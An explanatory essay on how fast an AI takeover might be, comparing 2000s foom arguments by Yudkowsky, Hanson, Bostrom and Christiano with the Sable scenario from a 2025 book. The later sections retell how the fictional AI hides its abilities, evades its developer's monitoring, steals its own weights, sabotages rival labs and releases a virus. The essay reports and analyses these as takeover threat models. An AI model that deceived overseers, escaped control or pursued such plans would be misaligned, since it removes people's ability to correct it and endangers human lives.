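# The speed of AI takeover in 2020s scenarios and in the earlier hours-to-days foom stories

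## What "fast" measures in an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain so much power that humans can no longer stop or correct them. Most people who worry about a takeover imagine a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If human control stood in the way of those goals, the AI would have a reason to end that control, even if it bore humans no malice.

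Writers on AI have used "fast" for several different stretches of time. In the 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that would rewrite its own program and outgrow humanity within hours, days or weeks. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a fictional AI, Sable, takes over much more gradually and mostly out of sight. Whether this is a retreat from the earlier view depends on which stretch of time the earlier figure measured.

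Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to far above it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, opens with the classic argument for a steep rise, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

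The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has widened over the years. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) used it for an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, which suits the seed AI of the 2000s, a hand-written program able to understand and improve its own code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system, and even a laboratory where humans still do almost all the research with some help from AI. The wider meaning matters for speed because each round of improvement takes time, called the generation time, to get from one AI to its improved successor. If the generation time stays fixed, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can grow without limit by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

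Takeoff speed is also different from "timelines", the term forecasters use for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and takeoff speed is how quickly things change after it arrives. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who are relaxed about the risk now expect AGI within years but doubt that it will transform the physical world quickly.

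### Four durations

A takeover story contains at least four lengths of time, and each has its own start and finish.

| Duration | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain time | AI matches human AI researchers | AI could defeat humanity |
| Hidden period | An AI begins to prepare a takeover unrecognised | Humans recognise what it is doing, or it no longer needs to hide |
| Takeover time | An AI makes its first independent move against its developers | Humans cannot stop it |
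| Time to extinction | Humans lose control | The last humans die |

An AI takeover can be called fast or slow depending on which period is measured. Suppose a company's AI matches the company's own researchers in January 2031 and needs three years to become strong enough to defeat humanity. Halfway through, it secretly starts planning a takeover. One night in January 2034 it copies itself out of the company's computers, and by morning it controls so many power grids and communication networks that nobody can shut it down. It still needs people to run its factories, however, and the last humans die forty years later. In this story, the capability gain took three years, the hidden period eighteen months, the takeover one night and the extinction four decades.

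The durations overlap, so they do not add up to the length of the story. A small change in the plot can also lengthen one without lengthening another, and a longer takeover helps the defenders only if they can see some of it. If the AI had secretly copied itself out in the month it began to plan, the takeover time would have been eighteen months instead of one night, but the humans would have had no more warning.

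Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson came to this point in December 2008, near the end of a long debate on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a takeoff of one week and would survive one of two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". He had allowed more time for the AI to gain capability, but Hanson's objection was about how long it would stay hidden. Yudkowsky also seems to have meant a human project guarding its work, rather than an AI deceiving the people who built it. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* came closer to describing deception by the AI, suggesting that even over six months it could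 probably stay hidden until it was able to seize control very suddenly.

Common definitions of takeoff blur the difference between gaining capability and taking control. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines takeoff as the transition from some threshold, often human level, to an AI that is superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". This mostly describes capability gain, since an AI may be able to take control well before it does so. But a reader can easily conclude that a three-day takeoff means an AI takes over the world in three days.

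### Bostrom's calendar and Christiano's doublings

The best-known scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He distinguished them because the time available limits how people can respond.

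*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out the simple model behind the scale:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and people. Later the AI would pass the "crossover", the point beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. If recalcitrance stayed level or fell in the meantime, the rate of improvement would climb steeply, and he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The guide's writer was not persuaded, and doubted the assumption that progress before the crossover would either be explosive already or bring the crossover close.

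A three-week takeoff fits none of Bostrom's classes, because it is too long for "minutes to days" and too short for "months or years". LessWrong instead classes a takeoff of "minutes, days, or months" as hard and one of years or decades as soft, so a four-month takeoff, which is moderate under Bostrom's definition, is hard under LessWrong's.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of measure in 2018, based on the world economy instead of the machine. By his definition, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A one-year doubling means 100% growth. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is still faster than any living person has seen the world economy grow. At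 3% a year, closer to what the world is used to, output takes about 23 years to double.

The same two-year takeoff can be moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on Christiano's. If AI reaches human level at the start of 2030 and superintelligence at the end of 2031, Bostrom's scale classes the takeoff as moderate, whatever happens to the economy. Suppose world output grows by 4% in both 2028 and 2029, by 10% in 2030 and by 20% in 2031, then doubles during 2032. Output would have risen by only about 43% over the four years before 2032. Christiano's definition would make this takeoff fast, because output doubled in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. For the takeoff to be slow, growth would have had to average 19% a year from 2028 on, so AI below human level would have had to transform the economy before 2030, when Bostrom's measurement begins.

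In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed more about the world just before superintelligence than about superintelligence itself. Christiano argued that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would already have large effects. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep the weaker systems from affecting world output much. He mainly expected that growth would stay at 5% a year and that everybody would then fall over dead "in 3 seconds".

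The three seconds are rhetorical, but the broader prediction is serious, and it exposes a limit of the economic measure. In one path Yudkowsky sketched in the same exchange, an AI hides its abilities, builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and experiments until it becomes superintelligent. This could take a long time and barely show up in output figures. Under Christiano's test, it would count as a fast takeoff no matter how long the preparations lasted. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* reaches a similar conclusion without a hidden AI. If the AI-driven part of the economy starts small and outgrows the rest, total output may barely move until AI is close to transformative, even though the technology developed gradually.

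History gives some support to Christiano's expectation of a gradual build-up. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output since prehistory for doublings that did not follow an earlier doubling over a span up to four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for the earlier period are sparse. On this evidence, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be very unusual, but something like it may have happened before.

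The same forecaster can give different odds of a fast takeoff depending on how he defines its start and end. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff*, Tom Davidson put the chance at about 25% that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them in under a year. When he counted only AI research tasks, he put the chance at about 10%. The first figure is higher because he expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be able to do well over 20% of AI research tasks, and progress would already be faster.

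Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She describes a classic fast view in which fully automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The superhuman AI then invents in months, weeks or days what would have taken humans centuries. In the view she labels slow, the feedback loop must also include factories and chip production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

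In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that differing definitions of AGI cause some of the disagreement among forecasters, but that much of it remains even when people share definitions and data. The dispute about takeoff is real, but it is hard to identify until one knows which period each side is measuring.

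### Whose stories, and what "weeks or hours" referred to

The older stories come mainly from Yudkowsky and the organisation around him, which took the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of the newer ones are by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Soares, so a change in the story may show how the same people's thinking developed. Other writers of the 2020s, including the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, have published their own scenarios and takeoff models, and agreement between them and MIRI on a slower pace would not prove that MIRI's views had changed.

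Yudkowsky's clearest early statement about time dates from 1 December 2008, when he wrote that he expected "a fast, local increase in capability". He defined fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" meant that the increase would happen inside one project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. This combination is called foom, or hard takeoff. The popular summary, "hours to days", describes only the fast end of his range. The slow end, at several weeks, falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes. Later retellings often give an even wider range. For example, Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* gives the typical foom story a window of "days, weeks, maybe months".

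Yudkowsky's figure in the 2008 statement is the time an AI would take to become capable of quickly producing technology that would take humans decades. It does not include the time until humans lose control or anyone dies, although both could follow soon after in his stories. The figure should therefore be compared with the time Sable needs to become that capable. Sable's months in hiding and the time it takes to gain physical power should be compared with the corresponding periods in the older accounts, which were much less explicit about them.

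## How the 2000s stories reach takeover in hours, days or weeks

In the stories of the 2000s, takeover is fast mostly because the AI improves its own software. Once it reaches roughly the skill of a human AI researcher, it does this on computers it already has, and within weeks or less it becomes far more capable than the people who built it. It then uses that ability to get physical machinery of its own, and humans can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky explained the self-improvement at length but usually gave the step to physical machinery a few sentences.

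### A program that improves its own design

The idea began as an argument about hardware. In the 1990s Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing power doubled every eighteen months and computers then took over the research. Suppose each doubling takes eighteen months of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on the machines they improve. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and all the later ones fit into another four and a half. In this calculation, computing power becomes infinite after three years. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the question "horrifyingly naive", but he kept its underlying point that the future contains a feedback loop the past did not have.

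Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) moved the self-improvement loop from hardware to software. Programmers would at first improve the seed AI's code, and the AI would gradually take over that work.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave the example of programmers who ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI stores its own memories by the old method. If it finds a better one, it can install it in itself and start the next task with an improved mind. Humans have never been able to do this, because natural selection built the human brain and the science humans developed has not rewired it. Yudkowsky therefore thought that past economic growth was a poor guide to the growth of a self-improving AI.

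The self-improvement loop stalls if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky concluded from evolution that the search for better brains had not met sharply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet they can do vastly more than a chimpanzee's.

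However, this evidence stops at about the human level, where a foom begins. As evidence about minds above that level, Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws of human thinking. He argued that scientists spend so much of their effort on false leads and distractions that removing the waste would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can see a flaw without knowing how to fix it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

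Yudkowsky also considered how an AI might reach the human level. He most feared that programmers who only partly understood intelligence would build a mind duller than their own but much faster, and that it would modify itself until it understood AI theory and took off. He thought it less likely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to improve itself, and he granted that this would count somewhat against his view. The language models of the 2020s came closer to this smoother path, since companies trained one generation after another.

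### The growth equation

To show what the loop does to growth, Yudkowsky used the example of a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. A short equation covers this case as well as slower and faster ones:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here I is the AI's intelligence, treated as a single number, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the pace, and the exponent k measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If k is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. If k equals 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and I becomes infinite in a finite time.

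Let I start at 1 and c equal 1 per year. The solution is (1 + t/2)² for k = ½, e^t for k = 1 and 1/(1 − t) for k = 2, where t is the time in years.

| Intelligence reaches | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 10.8 months |
| 100 times | 18 years | 4.6 years | 11.9 months |
| 1,000 times | 61 years | 6.9 years | 9 hours short of a year |

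With k = 2, the AI needs six months for its first doubling. It later rises from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level in just over three days, and from 1,000 to 10,000 times in about eight hours. Somebody who started timing when the AI reached 100 times its starting level would see a takeoff of days or hours, although the whole process took a year.

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. This leads to the same equation if the AI does all the work on itself and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Then k is 1 if recalcitrance is constant, 2 if it halves each time intelligence doubles, and ½ if it grows with the square root of intelligence. On these assumptions, intelligence grows to infinity in a finite time only if improvements become easier as the AI gets smarter.

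Yudkowsky did not believe that such equations could describe a real AI. He expected sudden jumps and bottlenecks, and he assumed that physics would stop the growth somewhere far above the human level. In *Hard Takeoff* he made a qualitative prediction that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve very rapidly. He thought gradual improvement on a human timescale was improbable because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

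The equation gives this argument only limited support. An exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but an exponent slightly above 1 can still produce slow growth for a very long time. With k = 1.1 and c = 0.03 per year, the equation takes more than three centuries to reach infinity. Hanson objected more broadly that anyone can get explosive growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. In real economies, dozens of factors develop together and several such loops run at once, yet the result is usually exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

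### Why a week seemed long enough

The constant c could as easily be 1 per century as 1 per hour, so the figure of weeks or hours needed other support, some of which came from the speed of computer chips. On 8 December 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that a week sounds short only to a human. A processor running at two billion cycles a second can carry out about 10^15 sequential steps in a week. A neuron firing 100 times a second would need nearly 400,000 years to fire that many times. He also thought that physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than ours, in which case a week would hold about 19,000 years of thought. These comparisons show that a week could contain a great deal of computation, but not how much an AI would need for one important discovery or how long it would have to wait for experiments.

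Another part of the argument was that the AI would not have to wait for new equipment. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors whose planned improvements would take another fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky contrasted the hominid brain, which grew roughly fivefold over five million years, with an AI that spreads onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI improve only ten times faster. At that rate the fifty years would shrink to five, so the stolen computers alone would not produce a foom. The rest of the speedup would have to come from improvements that made further improvements easier.

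Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why waiting times matter. Each neutron in it led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had produced that average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. By analogy, he called an AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

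The same paper describes a world in which self-improvement fizzles out because an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. In base 10, a million units of work bring a gain of 6, and reinvesting that gain raises it only to about 6.000003. Even very fast computers would not help much in such a world.

In the classic picture, the seed AI also didn't need long retraining after each change. When programmers replace one method in a hand-written program, the program's stored knowledge can stay in place. The seed AI could therefore test a change and benefit from it almost at once. This shortens the generation time, which is central to the later scenarios of automated AI research.

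### From better software to physical power

An AI that exists only as software depends on people for electricity and repairs. In Yudkowsky's accounts, it ends this dependence through molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things with the precision of single molecules. The AI designs proteins and orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet. The proteins serve as simple molecular factories, which then build better ones.

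Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) put the elapsed time at about a week from when the AI could solve the protein folding problem. In 2013 he kept the same route and mentioned laboratories that advertised a 72-hour turnaround. That was a real commercial delivery time, but the remaining few days had to cover all the steps nobody had ever done, including getting the new machinery to work. Later writers have doubted that physical technology could develop so fast.

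The week also began only after the AI had become extremely capable. It started when the AI could predict the structures of proteins, but that ability no longer marks the arrival of a superintelligence. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold have since learned to do this far better than people can, without being generally intelligent. Designing proteins that work together as a factory is much harder.

### Which period each figure measured

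Yudkowsky's figures refer to different parts of the story, and only some of them describe the foom itself.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2008 | "weeks or hours" | Capability gain time |
| 2 December 2008 | 5,000 times the hardware in five minutes | One step within the capability gain |
| 10 December 2008 | "some number of years" | The development of the AI before it can sustain its own improvement |
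| 11 December 2008 | Two years would still be fast enough for the argument | Capability gain time |
| 2008, *Global Risk* chapter | About a week | The step from protein design to molecular machinery, which falls within the takeover time if the AI is acting against its developers |
| 2013 | 72 hours | Delivery of the ordered proteins |

The figures in the 2000s stories are easy to confuse with one another, and none of them is a time to extinction. On 7 December 2008 Hanson summarised the view as a single AI going from "weak and unnoticed" to taking over the world within a few weeks, with no stage at which others could see it and still destroy it. Three days later he put the time at roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that years of development would come first.

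In his 2023 critique *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the engineer Jacob Cannell described the classic story as one in which the AI improves itself, develops nanotechnology and kills everyone "within a matter of days or even hours". This range is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 figure, but Cannell's version is faster because the range also covers human extinction.

### Hanson's case for many small, shared innovations

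Hanson also expected rapid growth. Yudkowsky cites him as predicting a world economy that doubles every month to every year once machines can do human work. Hanson mainly objected to the claim that this growth would be "local". He thought many projects and companies would share it, so no single AI could get far ahead of the rest.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never came close to taking over an industry, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson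 thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and a large community of builders and users usually supplies them.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart's team missed the point, since the mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain. His reply is fair if an AI can redesign itself through a few deep insights. But if intelligence consists mostly of accumulated detail, a self-improving AI would face much the same problem as Engelbart's team. In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right and which nobody could suddenly perfect with a grand theory.

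Hanson also estimated that an AI would need around sixty doublings of its capability to grow from unimportant to world-dominating, or one every three hours or so to do it in a week. Twenty deep insights that each doubled the AI's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would need an improvement of "two to six orders of magnitude" to get from the critical point to nanotechnology. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so by his figures Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough. Hanson was measuring capability by something like economic output, and humanity's output is some ten billion times one person's. Yudkowsky expected the AI to win with a technology that nobody else had, long before it could match the world's output.

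They also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that AI projects used such different designs that improvements would stay within the project that made them. Even two AIs looking at the same apple, he argued, would store what they saw in different forms. Hanson replied that researchers neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, whereas commercial software tends to settle on common standards. He expected useful AI to need a huge stock of inherited human knowledge, and he called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right architecture would be enough. Language models have since learned from an enormous stock of human writing, which fits his emphasis on content, but they did so largely by processing raw text with a general learning method, which he had thought could not work.

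Sharing would not necessarily protect humans either. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could keep pace with one another while leaving people behind, and might then agree to exclude them. Hanson thought the AIs would not exterminate humans, because doing so would endanger the property rights and other institutions that kept peace among the AIs. Hanson's argument against a single runaway AI is therefore stronger than his argument that humans would be safe among many AIs.

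### Retraining, chips and the efficiency of the brain

By 2023 the most capable AI systems were neural networks, which store their knowledge in billions of numbers called weights. A long training process adjusts these weights, so an AI that designed a better neural network would normally have to train it before benefiting from the new design. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) used this training requirement to estimate a minimum time for each round of self-improvement.

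He assumed that training a human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. A million such chips can perform about 10^21 operations a second. At his upper estimate, one training run would occupy all of them for 28 hours, and a successor that needed ten times as much training would take nearly twelve days. At his lower estimate, the first run would take 17 minutes. He allowed that an AI might then get perhaps three levels above human in a week, although by his own numbers it would finish the third level on the thirteenth day.

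The AI would also have to get hold of the chips. Cannell guessed that only a tenth of them were available to rent, and put the cost of renting all of them at over a million dollars an hour. Training would have to work well on machines scattered around the world, or each round would take ten to a hundred times longer. Ten times as many chips would cut the training times to a tenth. Cannell accepted that more hardware would shift his estimates, but argued that every year without a foom would also leave the AI facing a more capable civilisation.

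Some readers replied that large training runs would be rare because an AI could adjust and combine existing networks, which takes much less computing. One reader expected improvements of about a hundredfold over six to twelve months, with humans and AI working together, and considered that dangerous enough. That timeline allows for rapid self-improvement, but not for a foom within a few days.

Yudkowsky had argued that far better software was possible, so an AI might need fewer chips. Among his examples was AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell responded that AlphaZero had used 5,000 specialised chips to play far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Go is also simple enough for a computer to simulate perfectly, but an AI learning to run a laboratory or a factory cannot practise in the same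 way.

The longest argument was about the brain. In late 2021 Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computing was about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow, which suggested a lot of room for improvement. Cannell argued that the brain was already close to the best practical compromise between energy, speed and size. He said a signal between neurons does more than flip a simple switch, so it needs far more than the theoretical minimum energy. He was equally sceptical of nanotechnology, because living cells already work close to the physical limits for molecular machines.

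Another participant in the dispute, spxtr, quoted Yudkowsky's answer that each signal involves thousands of molecules and ions that the cell must then pump back. Yudkowsky could not see how such a process came anywhere near the limit. A user called DaemonicSigil took the same side in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

A prize contest drew over a hundred technical comments on Cannell's physics. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), one entrant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable carrying a signal loses less than a hundredth of the energy Cannell had treated as a theoretical minimum. The organiser, who had previously given a talk presenting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it but still found many of its points about design trade-offs sensible.

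Even if Cannell had been right about the brain, an AI would not have to fit inside a skull. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* observed that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot far surpass humans, but it gives less support to a takeover in hours, days or weeks, because a factory takes time to build. The retraining limit depends less on the physics of neurons, although Cannell's figures assume that nobody finds a vastly more efficient way to train an AI.

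Cannell concluded that a foom within days was possible but unlikely. He still considered AI dangerous and expected power-seeking AIs to use "much more covert strategies for world domination".

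## The 2025 book's takeover, month by month

Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on covert strategies of the kind Cannell expected. Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of their book, three chapters and a short coda, to its story. Sable escapes from the company that built it and takes over the world while people still regard it as a useful product. It becomes superintelligent about three years after leaving the laboratory, when humans have already lost. The story's very fast stretches come at the beginning and the end.

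### The first night

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable differs from earlier models in three ways. It has a long-term memory more like a person's, it reasons mostly in strings of numbers (vectors) instead of words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Its maker, Galvanic, tests it on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when the book came out. Sable works on them overnight, for sixteen hours, on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI.

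AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's arithmetic for that night. At a hundred vectors a second on each GPU, Sable produces more than a trillion vectors. If each vector equals one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much. Neither this figure nor Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison of processors with neurons establishes how much thinking a given discovery needs.

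Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and the rest to learning and to improving the way it thinks. After an hour its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring no longer reliably detects thoughts of escape. Sable sees that it could get more of what it wants without Galvanic's restrictions. It has no direct access to the internet, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work. It therefore thinks in a way that will make the training pass its plans on to later copies. It solves a few of the problems but chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it could, because a proof would draw too much attention.

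The engineers are pleased with the results the next morning and go ahead with the training. A few days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

### From the release to the pandemic

Once customers run copies of Sable on their own networks, the copies begin to work together. Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, from Galvanic and gets hold of 2,000 GPUs, where one copy can run without anyone watching it. The book suggests several ways Sable could do each of these things, so the plot doesn't depend on any one of them.

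This independent copy has only a hundredth of the hardware that Sable had on the first night. At the same speed per GPU, it would need 1,600 hours, or about 67 days, to do as much thinking as Sable did in those sixteen hours. Sable has other copies at work on its customers' machines, but unlike the AI in *Hard Takeoff*, it does not gain a vast amount of new hardware by escaping, so it becomes freer without becoming smarter.

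Galvanic is meanwhile preparing Sable-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate Sable. Sable breaks into the company's systems and replaces Sable-mini's finished weights with weights of its own design. When Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, Sable has enough copies running to pay attention to every person on Earth.

Over the next two months these copies quietly gather money and influence. They earn wages as remote freelancers, run scams, befriend lonely people and set up social media accounts with human help. Sable also influences lobbyists, encourages research on robots and looks for ways into biological laboratories.

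After another three months, its main concern is that somebody else will build a competing AI. It spoils other companies' training runs, creates scandals and turns researchers against their employers. However, it cannot reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection. It starts looking for a way to weaken human control everywhere without destroying the power stations, factories and data centres it still needs.

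Sable settles on an engineered virus. The illness seems mild at first, but about a month later it causes several kinds of cancer, and by the time the authorities understand what has happened, the virus has spread around the world. They arrest a researcher, so the blame falls on a human. Existing drugs are too scarce and do not treat every type of cancer. Sable-mini can design a cure for an individual patient in about an hour, so humanity runs it on every GPU in the world, which lets Sable choose whom to save.

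Six months after the outbreak, roughly 800 million people, 10% of humanity, are dead. The dead include a disproportionate number of AI researchers. So many jobs are empty that nobody resists automation any longer. A year later the cancers return, and factories begin to make humanoid robots to replace the workers who died. After one more year the narrator addresses the reader, whose AI doctor has just diagnosed cancer.

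### Adding up the three years

Most of the story's steps have a stated length. The running total in this table counts the others as taking no time.

| Step | Stated length | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight run | 16 hours | 0 months |
| Release to corporate customers | Days later | 0 months |
| Theft of the weights, replacement and release of Sable-mini | None | 0 months |
| Gathering money and influence | 2 months | 2 months |
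| Rival AI becomes the main concern | After another 3 months | 5 months |
| Sabotage of rivals, design and release of the virus | None | 5 months |
| 10% of humanity dead | 6 months after the outbreak | 11 months |
| Cancers return, robots replace workers | 1 year later | 23 months |
| The reader falls ill | Another year later | 35 months |
| Sable redesigns itself and becomes superintelligent | 3 years after leaving the laboratory | 36 months |
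| New molecular machinery | About a week | 36 months |
| Death of the last humans | None | Unknown |

The stated intervals add up to 35 months, which leaves one month of the three years for the theft, all the preparation of Sable-mini, most of the sabotage and the design of the virus. That is very little time even for Sable, so "three years" is probably a round figure. The sum assumes that the cancers return a year after the six-month mark. If they return a year after the outbreak, the intervals add up to 29 months and leave seven for everything else.

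The story is less definite about when humans lose. Sable makes its first move against Galvanic on the first night, so the takeover time starts there. It could end as early as the outbreak, around the fifth month, or during the next six months, as the world hands its computers and then its jobs to AI. The takeover would then take between five months and about a year. The hidden period lasts at least as long, since Sable keeps passing for a helpful product throughout the pandemic.

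Extinction takes even longer. If humans lose control within the first year, some are still alive at least two years later. Sable keeps many people alive because it needs them to run its infrastructure until it has enough robots to replace them.

### Why Sable does not redesign itself sooner

Soon after it escapes, Sable tries to make itself smarter, but it runs into the same difficulty that Galvanic had with Sable. It could train a more capable successor by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, but the training would also change the successor's goals. The result might be a powerful AI with goals different from Sable's. Sable could avoid this by redesigning itself by hand, but it does not understand its own workings well enough, so it does not spend its hidden months making itself smarter.

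The seed AI of the 2000s had less of this problem, because it could improve one part of its code and leave its goals alone. Sable is a neural network, and its goals are somewhere among an enormous number of weights that neither it nor anyone else can interpret. The AI therefore has a reason to wait when the story is about neural networks instead of hand-written programs.

More chips would shorten the retraining delays that Cannell described, but Sable would still need to know which changes to its weights would preserve its goals. In the story, the breakthrough comes more than a year after the world has put every GPU to work on Sable-mini.

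Sable does some AI research, but before the pandemic it mostly gains money, access and influence over people. On the first night it finds better ways to think, and later it designs the weights for Sable-mini. It also experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders", in the book's words as quoted by AI in Context. One of these versions designs the virus. A narrow, obedient specialist is presumably less likely to become a rival than a smarter general successor.

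In the book, Sable avoids retraining itself because of the risk to its goals, but in a popular retelling it does retrain itself. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a 40-minute video of the story for its AI in Context series, and *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* links to the comparison with the book. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights directly. With this version, the makers wanted to show that a more capable version of existing AI might be dangerous without any major new invention.

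The difficulty itself does not fix the wait at three years. The story could have had Sable understand its own workings after three months or thirty years. An AI might not wait at all if it cared less about keeping its present goals, or if its developers had ordered it to improve itself.

### Where the fast parts went

Three years after Sable leaves the laboratory, it achieves a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. It now fully understands its own thinking, so it can write a smarter version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. The smarter version does the same, and Sable rapidly becomes a superintelligence. In terms of Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance is high for three years and then collapses.

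This intelligence explosion and the technology that follows are both familiar from the older stories. Within about a week, roughly the time Yudkowsky allowed for this step in 2008, the superintelligence builds tiny factories that improve on ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells. It uses them to make self-replicating machines as strong as diamond, which may double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram would become nearly 17 tonnes in a day and about 280 million tonnes in two, if the machines did not run out of material or overheat first.

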